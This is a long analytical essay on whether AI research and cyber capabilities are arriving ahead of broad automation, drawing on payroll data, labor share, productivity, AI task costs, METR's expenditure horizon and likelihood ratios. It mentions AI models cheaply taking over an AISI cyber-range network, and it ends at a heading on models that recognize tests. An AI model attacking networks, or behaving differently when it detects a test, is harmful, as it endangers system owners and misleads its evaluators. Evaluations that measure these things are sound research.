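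In the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the decline in young workers' employment extends well beyond programmers, for example to customer service. Excluding all computer occupations barely changed the estimate for workers aged 22–25, and excluding technology firms made it only slightly smaller. Young workers' employment rose in about 30% of the most exposed occupations and in about 60% of the least exposed. If AI is the cause, employers are already using it to replace some beginners' work in a fairly wide range of offices, which is evidence against the idea that it is useful only for technical work.

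AI's effect on employment is still far from economy-wide. Experienced workers haven't fallen behind, occupations less exposed to AI are growing, and the white-collar jobs in the Burning Glass count make up only about a fifth of US payroll employment. This fits the view that AI research and cyber capabilities are arriving before broader automation, but slow adoption would produce the same figures even if all these capabilities had arrived together.

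A useful measure of breadth would count how many kinds of work the missing jobs come from. US statistics sort civilian work into 22 major occupational groups. For each group that is below its expected employment, let *s* be its share of all the missing jobs. The effective number of affected groups is then:

N = 1 / (sum of *s*²)

If computing accounts for 70% of the missing jobs and three other groups for 10% each, N is 1 / (0.49 + 0.03), or 1.9. If eleven groups contribute equally, N is 11. Because groups differ in size, N would be below 22 even if employment fell by the same percentage in every group. An N of 2 or 3 would suggest a narrow lead. A reasonable threshold for broad automation would be an N of at least 8, with the affected groups employing more than half of all workers.

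The count should also include experienced workers, since a shortage of openings for beginners can have many causes. The result should hold after adjustments for education and remote work, and it should cover in-person work such as retail or health care. Output in the affected industries must not have fallen, because a recession would also produce a high N. The expected level of employment is the weakest part of the calculation, as the dispute over starting dates shows, so it makes sense to compute N from several baselines and trust it only if the results agree.

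Much of the data for this is already public. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab launched its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) in June. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that one part, the Canaries Dashboard, updates the payroll results every month. Anyone can download the results by occupation. The first change to look for is an employment gap opening among workers over 30 in occupations outside computing, which the payroll data should show well before total employment does.

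## Labor share, productivity and output

Employment figures don't capture one way AI could replace workers. A company might keep all its staff but use AI for any additional work and stop raising pay. The number of jobs would stay the same, but the labor share would fall.

The labor share is workers' compensation, including benefits, divided by value added. Value added is what businesses earn from sales minus what they pay other businesses for materials and services. A bakery that sells $500,000 of bread and spends $200,000 on flour and electricity has value added of $300,000. If it pays its staff $180,000, its labor share is 60%. The other 40% goes to lenders, the tax office and the owner.

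### Why automation can push it either way

The usual model, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop, treats production as a list of tasks, each of which either people or machines do. If all tasks are equally important, then:

labor share = N / (N + (1 − N) × r^(σ − 1))

N is the share of tasks that people do, and r is the cost of a task done by a person relative to one done by a machine. σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily buyers shift their spending toward tasks that have become cheaper.

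Suppose people do 60% of tasks and cost the same as machines, so the labor share is 60%. AI then takes over another 10% of all tasks, leaving people with 50%. The new labor share depends on how cheap the machines are by then.

| Cost of a human task relative to a machine task | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2.25 times | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 4 times | 67% | 50% | 33% |

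When σ is below one, machine work takes up a smaller share of total spending as it gets cheaper, and spending shifts to the work people still do. Depending on σ, the same automation can lower the labor share, leave it at 60% or raise it to 67%.

This protection weakens as people do fewer of the tasks. If people did only a tenth of them and σ were still 0.5, a human task would have to cost about 180 times as much as a machine task to keep the labor share at 60%. A stable labor share is therefore weak evidence against early automation but strong evidence against AI doing most paid work.

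### The record low

*US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that workers in US nonfarm businesses received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had already reported a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The third-quarter figure can be a record only if BLS has since raised the second-quarter figure to at least 53.0%.

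Revisions of this size are ordinary. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported a first estimate of 54.1% for the first quarter, and Quartz (2026) reported 53.7% a month later. Revisions to growth rates, which BLS and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publish as annual rates, can be larger. The GDP figures come from BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

| 2026 figure | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
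|---|---|---|
| Labor share, first quarter | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| Labor share, second quarter | 52.8% | At least 53.0% |
| Productivity growth, first quarter | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 0.8% again |
| Productivity growth, second quarter | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Real GDP growth, third quarter | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The upward revision of US third-quarter GDP growth to 4.3% came largely from new software prices, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). This is particularly a problem for detecting AI's effects in the statistics, because if AI makes programming cheaper, measured real output depends on how quickly statisticians notice that software prices have fallen.

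Self-employment adds an error to the labor share that later revisions don't fix. A plumber's income is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her van and tools, and nobody can separate the two. BLS assumes that she earns the same per hour as employees in her sector. If she works 2,000 hours, takes home $150,000 and employees average $45 an hour, BLS counts $90,000 as labor income and the rest as capital income. If AI then helps her earn $200,000 in the same hours, BLS counts the whole gain as capital income, so the labor share falls even though she earns more.

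The recent fall in the labor share doesn't look much like automation. The labor share's growth rate is roughly the growth of hourly pay, minus the growth of output per hour, minus the growth of output prices. In the September BLS figures for all businesses, including farms, hourly pay grew 3.5% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour grew 2.1% and prices grew 4.7%. That implies the labor share fell 3.3%, or nearly two percentage points.

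Over the previous year, output per hour also grew 2.1%, but pay grew 4.3% and prices only 2.0%, so the labor share barely moved. The difference between the two years comes entirely from faster price growth and slower pay growth. If AI had been replacing workers, output per hour should have grown faster. Some of the extra profit may come from selling chips and building data centers, but then the labor share would have fallen because of spending on AI, not because AI was doing people's jobs.

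### How much work AI would have to replace

US GDP passed $31 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2025, according to VNBIS's *U.S. Economy in Q3 2025* (2026). If it has grown by 5% or 6% since then, it is now about $33 trillion. Nonfarm businesses produce about 76% of GDP, or $25 trillion, so one percentage point of their labor share is about $250 billion a year. That is a little under 2% of the roughly $13 trillion they pay their workers.

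AI would therefore have to replace about $250 billion of annual wages to lower the labor share by one point, if the dollar value of output stayed the same. If AI did the work for a fifth of the cost and competition passed all the savings on to customers, value added would fall too, and AI would have to replace about $430 billion of wages. The $250 billion hardly changes if the displaced workers find new jobs with an average labor share, because those jobs add to output as well as to pay.

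AI companies usually describe their size by annual run rate, recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often the latest month times twelve. These figures are unaudited, and companies can differ in what they include. A hypothetical combined run rate of $150 billion for the leading companies would equal less than 0.5% of GDP. Their contribution to GDP would be smaller, because some customers are abroad and some of the revenue pays foreign suppliers. Adding up run rates can also count the same dollar twice when one company sells a product built on another's model.

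But AI spending of even 0.5% of GDP is enough to affect the labor share if AI is cheap. If AI costs a fifth as much as the workers it replaces, $50 billion of spending could replace the $250 billion of wages. The effect depends on how much of the spending replaces workers. If a tenth of the $150 billion did, AI would have replaced $75 billion of wages and lowered the labor share by 0.3 points, which is less than the revision to the first-quarter figure. The true fraction is unknown, though two thirds of the firms using AI told the Census Bureau that they used it only to help people with their tasks.

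By the same arithmetic, automating AI research would change the labor share too little to detect. If AI companies employed 20,000 researchers at $500,000 a year each and replaced all of them, they would save $10 billion a year, and the labor share would fall by 0.04 percentage points.

### Productivity growth and its rival explanations

Productivity, measured as output per hour of work, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune, but by only 2.1% over the full year. The yearly figure is less erratic and equals the average since 1947. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 but close to the long-run average.

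Indeed Hiring Lab attributes recent productivity growth to recovery from the 2022 hiring surge. Companies hired more people than they needed, which lowered output per hour, and output has since caught up. If this is right, productivity growth should slow once staffing is back to normal.

Economists also credit AI investment with raising productivity, according to a January report in ColoradoBiz. Building a data center raises output, so investment can lift productivity without any automation. The same report mentions slower hiring, which raises output per hour as long as output keeps growing. RSM, a consulting firm, notes that the economy added an average of only 51,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2025, while GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. It also describes shocks from trade and immigration policy, either of which could have reduced hiring without AI.

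AI use by ordinary businesses is a less likely explanation for growth up to 2025. The Productivity Institute described adoption at the time as limited, though rising, and mostly confined to large firms. AI use may be contributing more now, but a moderate contribution would be hard to detect. For example, replacing $250 billion of wages with AI at a fifth of the cost would save $200 billion, or 0.8% of nonfarm business output. Over two years, that would add 0.4 points a year to productivity growth. This is small compared with the recent variation in the business sector, where yearly growth moved between 2.0% and 3.3% from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026.

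Some apparent productivity growth also comes from revisions to estimated hours. In March, BLS (2026) lowered its estimate of hours worked for each quarter from Q2 2024 to Q3 2025 without changing its estimate of output. This raised measured productivity growth in those quarters.

### From finished tasks to output

Faster work on individual tasks leads to a much smaller gain in final output, and software has the best data on how much smaller. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used records of each developer's AI use in a matched event study, which compares people who adopt a tool with similar people who have not.

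The researchers found that autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, which are saved changes to code, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage did not increase.

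Demirer and colleagues explain this with the weak-link hypothesis, that the slowest human steps hold back the whole chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, well below the 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett used for labor and experiments. In a simple model, suppose AI and human effort are the only inputs, AI effort rises in line with commits, and the weights are set so that 2.8 times as much AI effort produces 1.3 times as many releases. With an elasticity of 0.25, even unlimited AI effort would produce only 1.33 times as many releases. Nearly all of the gain from faster coding would already have happened, and further growth would have to come from the human steps.

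The weak links also affect the labor share. With an elasticity this low, cheaper coding could raise the share of the software budget that goes to the people who decide what to build, check it and release it, even as AI writes most of the code.

Releases are an imperfect measure of output, since one release can contain far more than another. Software that a company builds for its own use may never reach an app marketplace, and much of the benefit to other industries could come from such software. Users may also take a while to find new apps. But usage counts are closer than commit counts to what GDP measures, because programs that nobody uses rarely earn anything.

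Another study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), followed a company that had told its engineers to double their output. Pull requests, which are proposed code changes usually reviewed by a colleague, rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. Such a close match to the target is a reason for caution, because engineers can meet it by splitting one change into two requests. Even if the doubling is real, code waiting for review has not yet reached any customer.

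### How late the signal would come

Standard economic data may also be poor at showing where automation will happen. *AI Automates Skills, Not Jobs. Our Metrics Have Not Caught Up* (Chopra, 2026), an MIT Media Lab article, compares US states' exposure to AI using the Iceberg Index, which estimates how far current AI abilities overlap with the skills a state's workers use. Unemployment, income per person and GDP each explain only about 5% of the variation in the index between states. A narrower index, which covers mostly technology work where AI is already in use, does correlate with GDP.

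Chopra calls this a measurement failure, but the result shows only that today's economic data can't identify which places are most exposed. The Iceberg Index estimates what AI could affect, so unemployment has no reason to follow it if AI has not yet replaced much work. A comparison of states at a single time also can't show whether GDP or unemployment would react once automation began. A better test would be whether productivity later grows faster in the most exposed states than in the others.

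How soon broad automation would show up in the national series depends mostly on how fast it happens. If AI replaced another $250 billion of wages every year, the labor share would fall by about a point a year. It recently fell by nearly two points in one year without faster productivity growth, so a decline caused by AI would take at least two years to stand out. BLS publishes its first estimate about five weeks after a quarter ends, but it can revise hours more than a year later, so a cautious reader might wait close to three years. By then AI would have replaced about $750 billion of annual wages, or nearly 6% of what nonfarm businesses pay. If AI instead replaced a tenth of all wages in a single year, the labor share would drop by about five points, and two or three quarterly releases would probably be enough to show it.

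Prices can help distinguish a fall in the labor share caused by automation from the kind seen this year. Under broad automation, growth in output per hour should exceed its recent high of 3.3% for several quarters in a row, and the labor share should fall because pay lags behind productivity, without a jump in prices. Even this combination would appear only after employers had started to replace workers on a large scale.

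## What AI work costs

The labor-share arithmetic was based on the assumption that AI does a job for a fifth of what a worker costs. The real ratio varies widely by type of work, and that alone could affect which jobs employers automate first.

The claim that AI is getting cheaper can refer to any of three prices. The price per token is the amount a provider charges for each token a model reads or writes. The price of a fixed level of performance is the lowest cost of reaching, say, 80% on a particular exam with any model. The cost per completed task also includes failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work.

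Even the price per token depends on the type of token. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding-agent runs at the list prices of one model, Kimi K3. With the model set to think briefly, output made up under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the bill. Cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and charges less for, made up about 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the bill. A provider could therefore halve one advertised price and lower its customers' bills by much less than half.

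### The cost of a completed task

If an attempt costs *a*, checking it costs *k*, and a share *p* of attempts succeed, then:

cost per completed task = (*a* + *k*) / *p*

In this made-up example, a newer model has cheaper tokens and a higher success rate, but it uses many more tokens because its reasoning is longer.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
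| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 4 million |
| Cost of an attempt | $2 | $20 |
| Cost of checking it | $10 | $10 |
| Success rate | 50% | 75% |
| Cost per completed task | $24 | $40 |

The newer model halves the token price but raises the cost of a completed task by two thirds. It would still be cheaper overall if checking cost more than $34, because it fails less often and so wastes less of the checker's time. Expensive reasoning is therefore worth paying for when an expert has to review the result, but not when anyone can check it at a glance.

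A little extra thinking sometimes greatly raises the success rate. On one task in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents working from the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. The extra thinking was worth paying for unless it more than doubled the combined cost of an attempt and its check. But agents given more structured instructions for the same task succeeded 99.6% of the time, so some of the thinking a buyer pays for may be making up for a vague request.

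The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it understates the cost of retrying when a model fails some tasks every time, as in ShellBench.

Redwood Research argues that cost will not limit automation much. Frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that ratio has not risen as the tasks have become longer. The figure counts only successful runs. If failed runs cost as much, the cost per success doubles to 6%. If a person also checks each attempt, and checking takes a tenth of the time they would need to do the task, the cost rises to (3% + 10%) / 50%, or 26% of the human cost. Even with free tokens, it would be 20%.

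An employer who doesn't check an agent's work pays for its mistakes instead. If an average mistake costs *L*, each task costs *a* + (1 − *p*) × *L*. Suppose a clerk who makes no errors costs $3 per invoice, while an agent costs 10 cents (*a*) and gets 98% right (*p*). The agent is cheaper only if an average mistake costs less than $145. That limit would rise to only $150 if the agent were free, but to $1,450 if it got 99.8% right, so reliability matters far more than the price of tokens for work like this.

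### Prices at a fixed level of performance

Epoch AI has tracked the token price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score. In its data to early 2025, the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the fastest falls were the most recent. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a similar fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance, from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens in about two years.

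These series overstate the saving if newer models use more tokens to reach the same score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available for them. It covers April 2024 to November 2025 and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. The SWE-bench estimate is the least certain because it comes from only 19 models.

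Some of this fall came from cheaper chips and some from competition. To remove both effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because any company can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left about a 3-fold yearly improvement in the algorithms. The distinction matters for forecasts because competition can lower prices only until profit margins reach zero.

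Epoch AI's newer report, *The Plunging Price of Thought* by Emberson and David Roodman, also accounts for the number of tokens used. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* (2026), its main result is that the cost has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question to reach 75% on GPQA Diamond, adjusted for guessing. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

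The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a new level of performance. On average, it falls 66% a quarter at that point (75-fold a year), but only 32% a quarter two years later (5-fold a year). One possible reason, reported in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, is that the first company to sell a new capability can charge a premium until rivals catch up. Epoch AI did not test this. Its five benchmarks cover mathematics, science, chess and puzzles, and developers may have trained models specifically to do well on them. The 13-fold figure also assumes that users always switch to the cheapest model, which few businesses do.

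Running the best models is getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. Roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending, though the share was much smaller on the mathematics and software tests. OpenAI once spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk, points out that reasoning models perform better on many tasks when more is spent on running them. New abilities may therefore first appear at prices that few users or evaluators would pay.

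### Zhu's price index

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline by applying the methods that statistical agencies use for computers and other fast-improving products. Tracking each model's own list price from January 2025 to July 2026 gives a fall of only 7% a year, because companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release a better one at a similar price. Adjusted for capability, token prices fell 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

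A 13-fold decline is a fall of 92%, so the two estimates are far apart. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of models. Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model at each level, whereas Zhu counts every listing equally, including those that hardly anyone buys. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu's method gives a fall of 86% a year, or 95% when models are weighted by usage.

The measured decline also depends on the months chosen. Half of the decline in Zhu's main index happened in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall.

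Zhu also tried to measure the price per task by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Whether that price rose or fell depends on the time window.

| Method | Months covered | Annual change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months together | April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
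| 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The last row converts a four-month change into an annual rate, so one unusual release could change it a lot. The token counts are a bigger problem because they come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months. In the November revision of the paper, Zhu withdrew the first version's per-task result because the data could not establish it. Even with better counts, the series would leave out failed attempts and human checking, so it is closer to the cost of an attempt than of finished work.

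### METR's expenditure horizon

METR (2026) proposed a measure that, unlike these series, compares AI with a person who has the same money to spend on the same problem. This measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would improve a result by the same amount. Below that budget the agent achieves more per dollar, and above it the human does.

The measure relies on agents running out of useful ideas sooner than people do. METR compares the problem to apple picking, where agents quickly gather the fruit they can reach and then get stuck. A second run doesn't double the gain, because the agent finds the same easy improvements that the first run already made.

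In July 2026, METR estimated the labor cost of progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time on fixed hardware. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. METR concluded that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

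METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from the record of March 2026. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000 for tokens and computing over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR re-ran their solutions, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

The two best models achieved real but small speedups, about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. At METR's rate, a person would have achieved the same speedups for $3,750 and $2,500, respectively. If the agents used their whole budgets, Opus 4.8 cost about three times as much as a person and GPT-5.5 about four times as much. The contest's maintainer called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's.

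The horizons depend heavily on what human work costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 figure is more than METR spent on any run, so it must depend on an assumption about what the agent would have done with a larger budget.

The true human cost is probably above $2,500. METR left out one contributor's background thinking and discussion, which he put at about 500 hours. That is 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors spent working directly on each record. METR also couldn't count people who tried and never set a record. On the agent side, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents always had 32 chips available and used them wastefully. METR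 expects that a more efficient setup would cut the cost but would not change the horizons dramatically.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out the newest models of the time, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It also left out people working with agents, which is how most AI research is now done. The horizon is still useful to track. METR points out that if agents no longer run out of ideas before people do, the two curves no longer cross and the horizon disappears. If that were true across frontier AI research, the work would be automated by many definitions.

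### List prices, subsidies and budget caps

Nearly all of these figures use list prices, but large customers negotiate undisclosed discounts. Zhu warns that the prices buyers paid fell faster than the index if discounts grew over the period, and more slowly if discounts shrank. One model in Zhu's data had three different prices at release, depending on where a customer bought it.

A price can also differ widely from the cost of providing the service. A company that sells below cost to win customers makes automation look cheaper than it can remain, and one that charges a large premium for its best model makes automation look more expensive than it has to be. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026, which could reflect cheaper computing, thinner margins or both. AI companies pay only the running cost when they use their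 own models. If list prices are three times that cost, the median OpenAI researcher's agent use, worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, cost the company $800 a day.

A budget cap can hide what a model would do with more money, as AISI found when it relaxed its token limits. But results under a generous cap can overstate what an ordinary user would get, because few people would give an agent $10,000 to make a program 1% faster.

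### Who can pay for expensive success

Three kinds of work have enough data to estimate the cost per success, excluding any human checking. The AI figure in the freelance row is Claude Fable 5's budget of $150 per project in the Remote Labor Index, divided by its 15.8% success rate.

| Work | Cost to AI | Cost to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over AISI's Zero Energy network | $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, with no failures | Unknown, but an easier network takes an expert about 20 hours, or $3,000 at $150 an hour |
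| A 1.5% speedup in NanoGPT | Up to $10,000 | $3,750 |
| One accepted freelance project | Up to $950 | $200 (median) |

By this measure, network attacks are far ahead of both AI research and freelance work. The comparison somewhat favors cyber, because the model used for the attacks is several months newer than the others. Fable 5.2 has since passed 41.3% of the freelance projects, which would lower the cost per passed project to about $360 if its budget was also $150 per project. A client who could tell beforehand which projects the agent would pass would pay at most $150 for each. Still, a network attack already costs little more than an hour of an expert's time, while agents working alone were the more expensive option for most of the freelance work.

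High costs matter less to buyers with a lot at stake. A company that spends $100 million on a training run would save $1 million from a 1% speedup, so it would pay an agent several times what a researcher costs if it can't hire enough good researchers. OpenAI's figures fit this, since $2,400 a day is twice what a researcher would earn in eight hours at METR's rate of $150 an hour. A government that wants access to a rival's network might also pay for hundreds of failed attempts. The owner of a small firm would not pay for that many failed attempts at processing invoices, because the whole job is worth $3.

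High prices therefore favor AI adoption in research and cyber work before the wider economy, but the falling price of a given level of performance limits how long that lead can last. Suppose AI can first do a task for $3,000 a time, but ordinary employers would pay only $30. The price would reach $30 in two to three years at the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall that Gundlach and colleagues measured, and in just under two at Epoch AI's 13-fold rate. Employers may also delay buying because they expect a better, cheaper service within months, a possibility raised in Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

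This delay applies to work where thinking makes up most of the cost, such as hard analysis or design. For work like the invoices, where most of the cost comes from checking and mistakes, tokens are already cheap enough, and wider use depends on agents that fail less often.

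## Reading the signals together

Each reading is more likely under some of the three hypotheses than under others. These likelihoods can be combined even though the signals are measured in dollars, hours, percentages and index points, which can't be added together. Combining them well requires allowing for how old each reading is, who produced it and in which direction it tends to be wrong.

The table compares the signals. The delay is the time between when AI can do the work and when the signal shows it. The figures are rough estimates.

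| Signal | Measures | Delay | Who controls the data | Main bias | If research and cyber come first | If they arrive together | If broad automation comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research handed to AI | Deployment | Months | AI companies | Staff choose what to hand over | High, and well ahead of other office work | High, with similar success in other office work | Low, with people still leading research |
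| Speed of AI development | Capability | Months | AI companies | Mostly checkable tasks | Faster, mainly in coding and research | Faster in every domain | Depends on chips and headcount |
| Cyber ranges | Capability | Weeks to months | AISI | No human defenders | Solved long before office tests | Solved at about the same time | Solved after office tests |
| Task length by domain | Capability | Months | METR, AISI, AI companies | Few long tasks, little outside software | Other work falls further behind | Lag stays at a few months | Other work overtakes software |
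| Tests of paid work | Capability | Months | Test makers, including OpenAI | Leave out clients and long jobs | Scores rise slowly | Scores rise with research scores | Reach expert level first |
| Business adoption | Deployment | Six months to years | Census Bureau | Counts light use | Low | Low at first | High, with AI replacing tasks |
| Employment by occupation | Deployment | One to three years | Payroll firms, government | Interest rates, remote work | Losses in few occupations | The same at first, then widespread | Losses in many occupations |
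| Labor share and productivity | Deployment | Two to three years | BLS | Price changes, revisions | Flat | Flat at first | Labor share falls, productivity jumps |
| Cost per completed task | Capability | Months | AI companies, test makers | List prices, no checking costs | Below human cost only in research and cyber | Below human cost everywhere at similar times | Below human cost in office work first |

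Delays can make AI research and cyber capabilities appear to be outpacing economy-wide automation when they aren't. Payrolls in June 2026 mostly reflect what employers thought of 2025's models, while AISI's latest cyber result comes from a model it tested before release. If the models behind two readings are a year apart and task length doubles every four months, the newer model can do tasks eight times as long. Comparing this year's payrolls with last year's cyber scores would be fairer.

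Two signals with opposite biases can be more useful than either alone. METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the developers in its uplift trial withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the trial probably understates the gain. Staff surveys probably overstate it, so the true gain likely lies between the two. If both signals erred upward, they would set no lower limit on the gain.

### Likelihood ratios

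A likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing a reading if one hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if another is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

new odds of A against B = old odds × P(reading if A) / P(reading if B)

A ratio of 1 changes nothing. The numbers below are made up to show the method, starting with equal probabilities for the three hypotheses.

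| | Research and cyber first | Arrival together | Broad automation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance of a flat labor share this year | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Probability after seeing it | 40% | 38% | 21% |
| Chance that office work falls further behind research on tests | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Probability after seeing both | 71% | 23% | 6% |

The flat labor share barely changes the odds between research and cyber capabilities coming first and arriving together with broad automation. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, because employers would be slow to replace workers in either case. It does count against broad automation coming first, by almost 2 to 1. The widening gap on tests has a likelihood ratio of 3 between the first two hypotheses, so it accounts for most of the change in their odds.

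A widening gap can be evidence for a research lead only if a steady gap would be evidence against it. If office work had not fallen further behind, the same assumptions would give 25%, 46% and 29%.

Measurement error moves the likelihood ratio toward 1. Suppose a reading is 90% likely under one hypothesis and 10% likely under another, a ratio of 9. If the measurement is wrong a fifth of the time, the chances become 74% and 26%, and the ratio drops to 2.8. Time horizon estimates have this problem at the top of their range, where the best models fail few tasks.

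### Signals that share a source

Three independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1, have a combined ratio of 27 to 1. But if all three come from the same company's records, the second and third may have been almost certain to agree with the first, whichever hypothesis is true. In that case they add very little evidence, and the combined ratio is only slightly above 3 to 1.

A small chance of a common error is enough to do this. Suppose each signal has a 60% chance of pointing to a research lead if there is one and a 20% chance if there isn't. Let *q* be the chance that a flaw in the company's records makes all three point that way regardless. The chance that all three agree is then:

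*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*³

where *p* is 0.6 or 0.2. With *q* at zero, the ratio is 27. At 1% it is about 12, and at 10% it is 2.7, less than one clean signal would provide.

The benchmark acceleration, the share of work that Claude leads, the staff polls and Kwa's code-count estimate of uplift all rely on Anthropic's own records or staff, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than four separate findings would be. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because employees answered with little effort.

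Reanalyzing the same data doesn't add a source either. Rodriguez writes that METR repeated its benchmark analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and models, and nearly every version still showed progress at about twice the old pace. This makes an error in the method less likely, but an error in the scores would affect every version. The philosopher Toby Ord treats part of the rise in the same scores as a one-time jump from Mythos's larger training run, and estimates an acceleration of about 1.4 times.

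METR's staff can reasonably be more confident than the public because they saw evidence that Anthropic redacted. They say this evidence made them take the doubling more seriously, but that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Outside data help more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Using outside data reduces the risk that one company's bad records distort the findings, but three results with a single cause are still closer to one piece of evidence than three. The most independent evidence available on the order of automation is probably AISI's cyber ranges, the Remote Labor Index and the payroll data, which different organizations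 produce in different ways.

### Slow adoption, secrecy and easy tests

Slow adoption in other industries can look like a lead in AI research capabilities. If AI became equally good at AI research and bookkeeping on the same day, usage data a year later would still show AI companies far ahead of accounting firms. High business use is therefore more informative about AI's capabilities than low use.

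Secrecy can hide a real lead. Anthropic finished training a model in July and had not released it by early November. The length of tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, so public tests may be about one doubling behind the models staff already use. This lag differs by domain, because AISI often tests models before release, while most tests of office work use public ones.

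Companies also choose which results to publish. Chan and colleagues expect them to share strong scores on research tests and leave out weak ones. The likelihood to use is therefore the chance that a company would *publish* a good result under each hypothesis, which differs less between hypotheses than the chance of getting one. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, such as how companies divide their computing power, and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. Regular mandatory reports would stop companies from choosing when to publish.

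Tests also appear first for tasks that are easy to check, and models improve fastest on these tasks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl made this point about reasoning models in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* in 2025, when gains were concentrated in mathematics, science questions and code. AI research and hacking may therefore look ahead of other work partly because so many of their tests have clear answers. Comparing tasks that are equally easy to check, such as fixing a bug and reconciling a set of accounts, would test this. If models do equally well on both, the apparent research lead is a lead in checkable work, which would still matter but would not extend to the parts of AI research that rely on judgment.

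### Models that recognize tests

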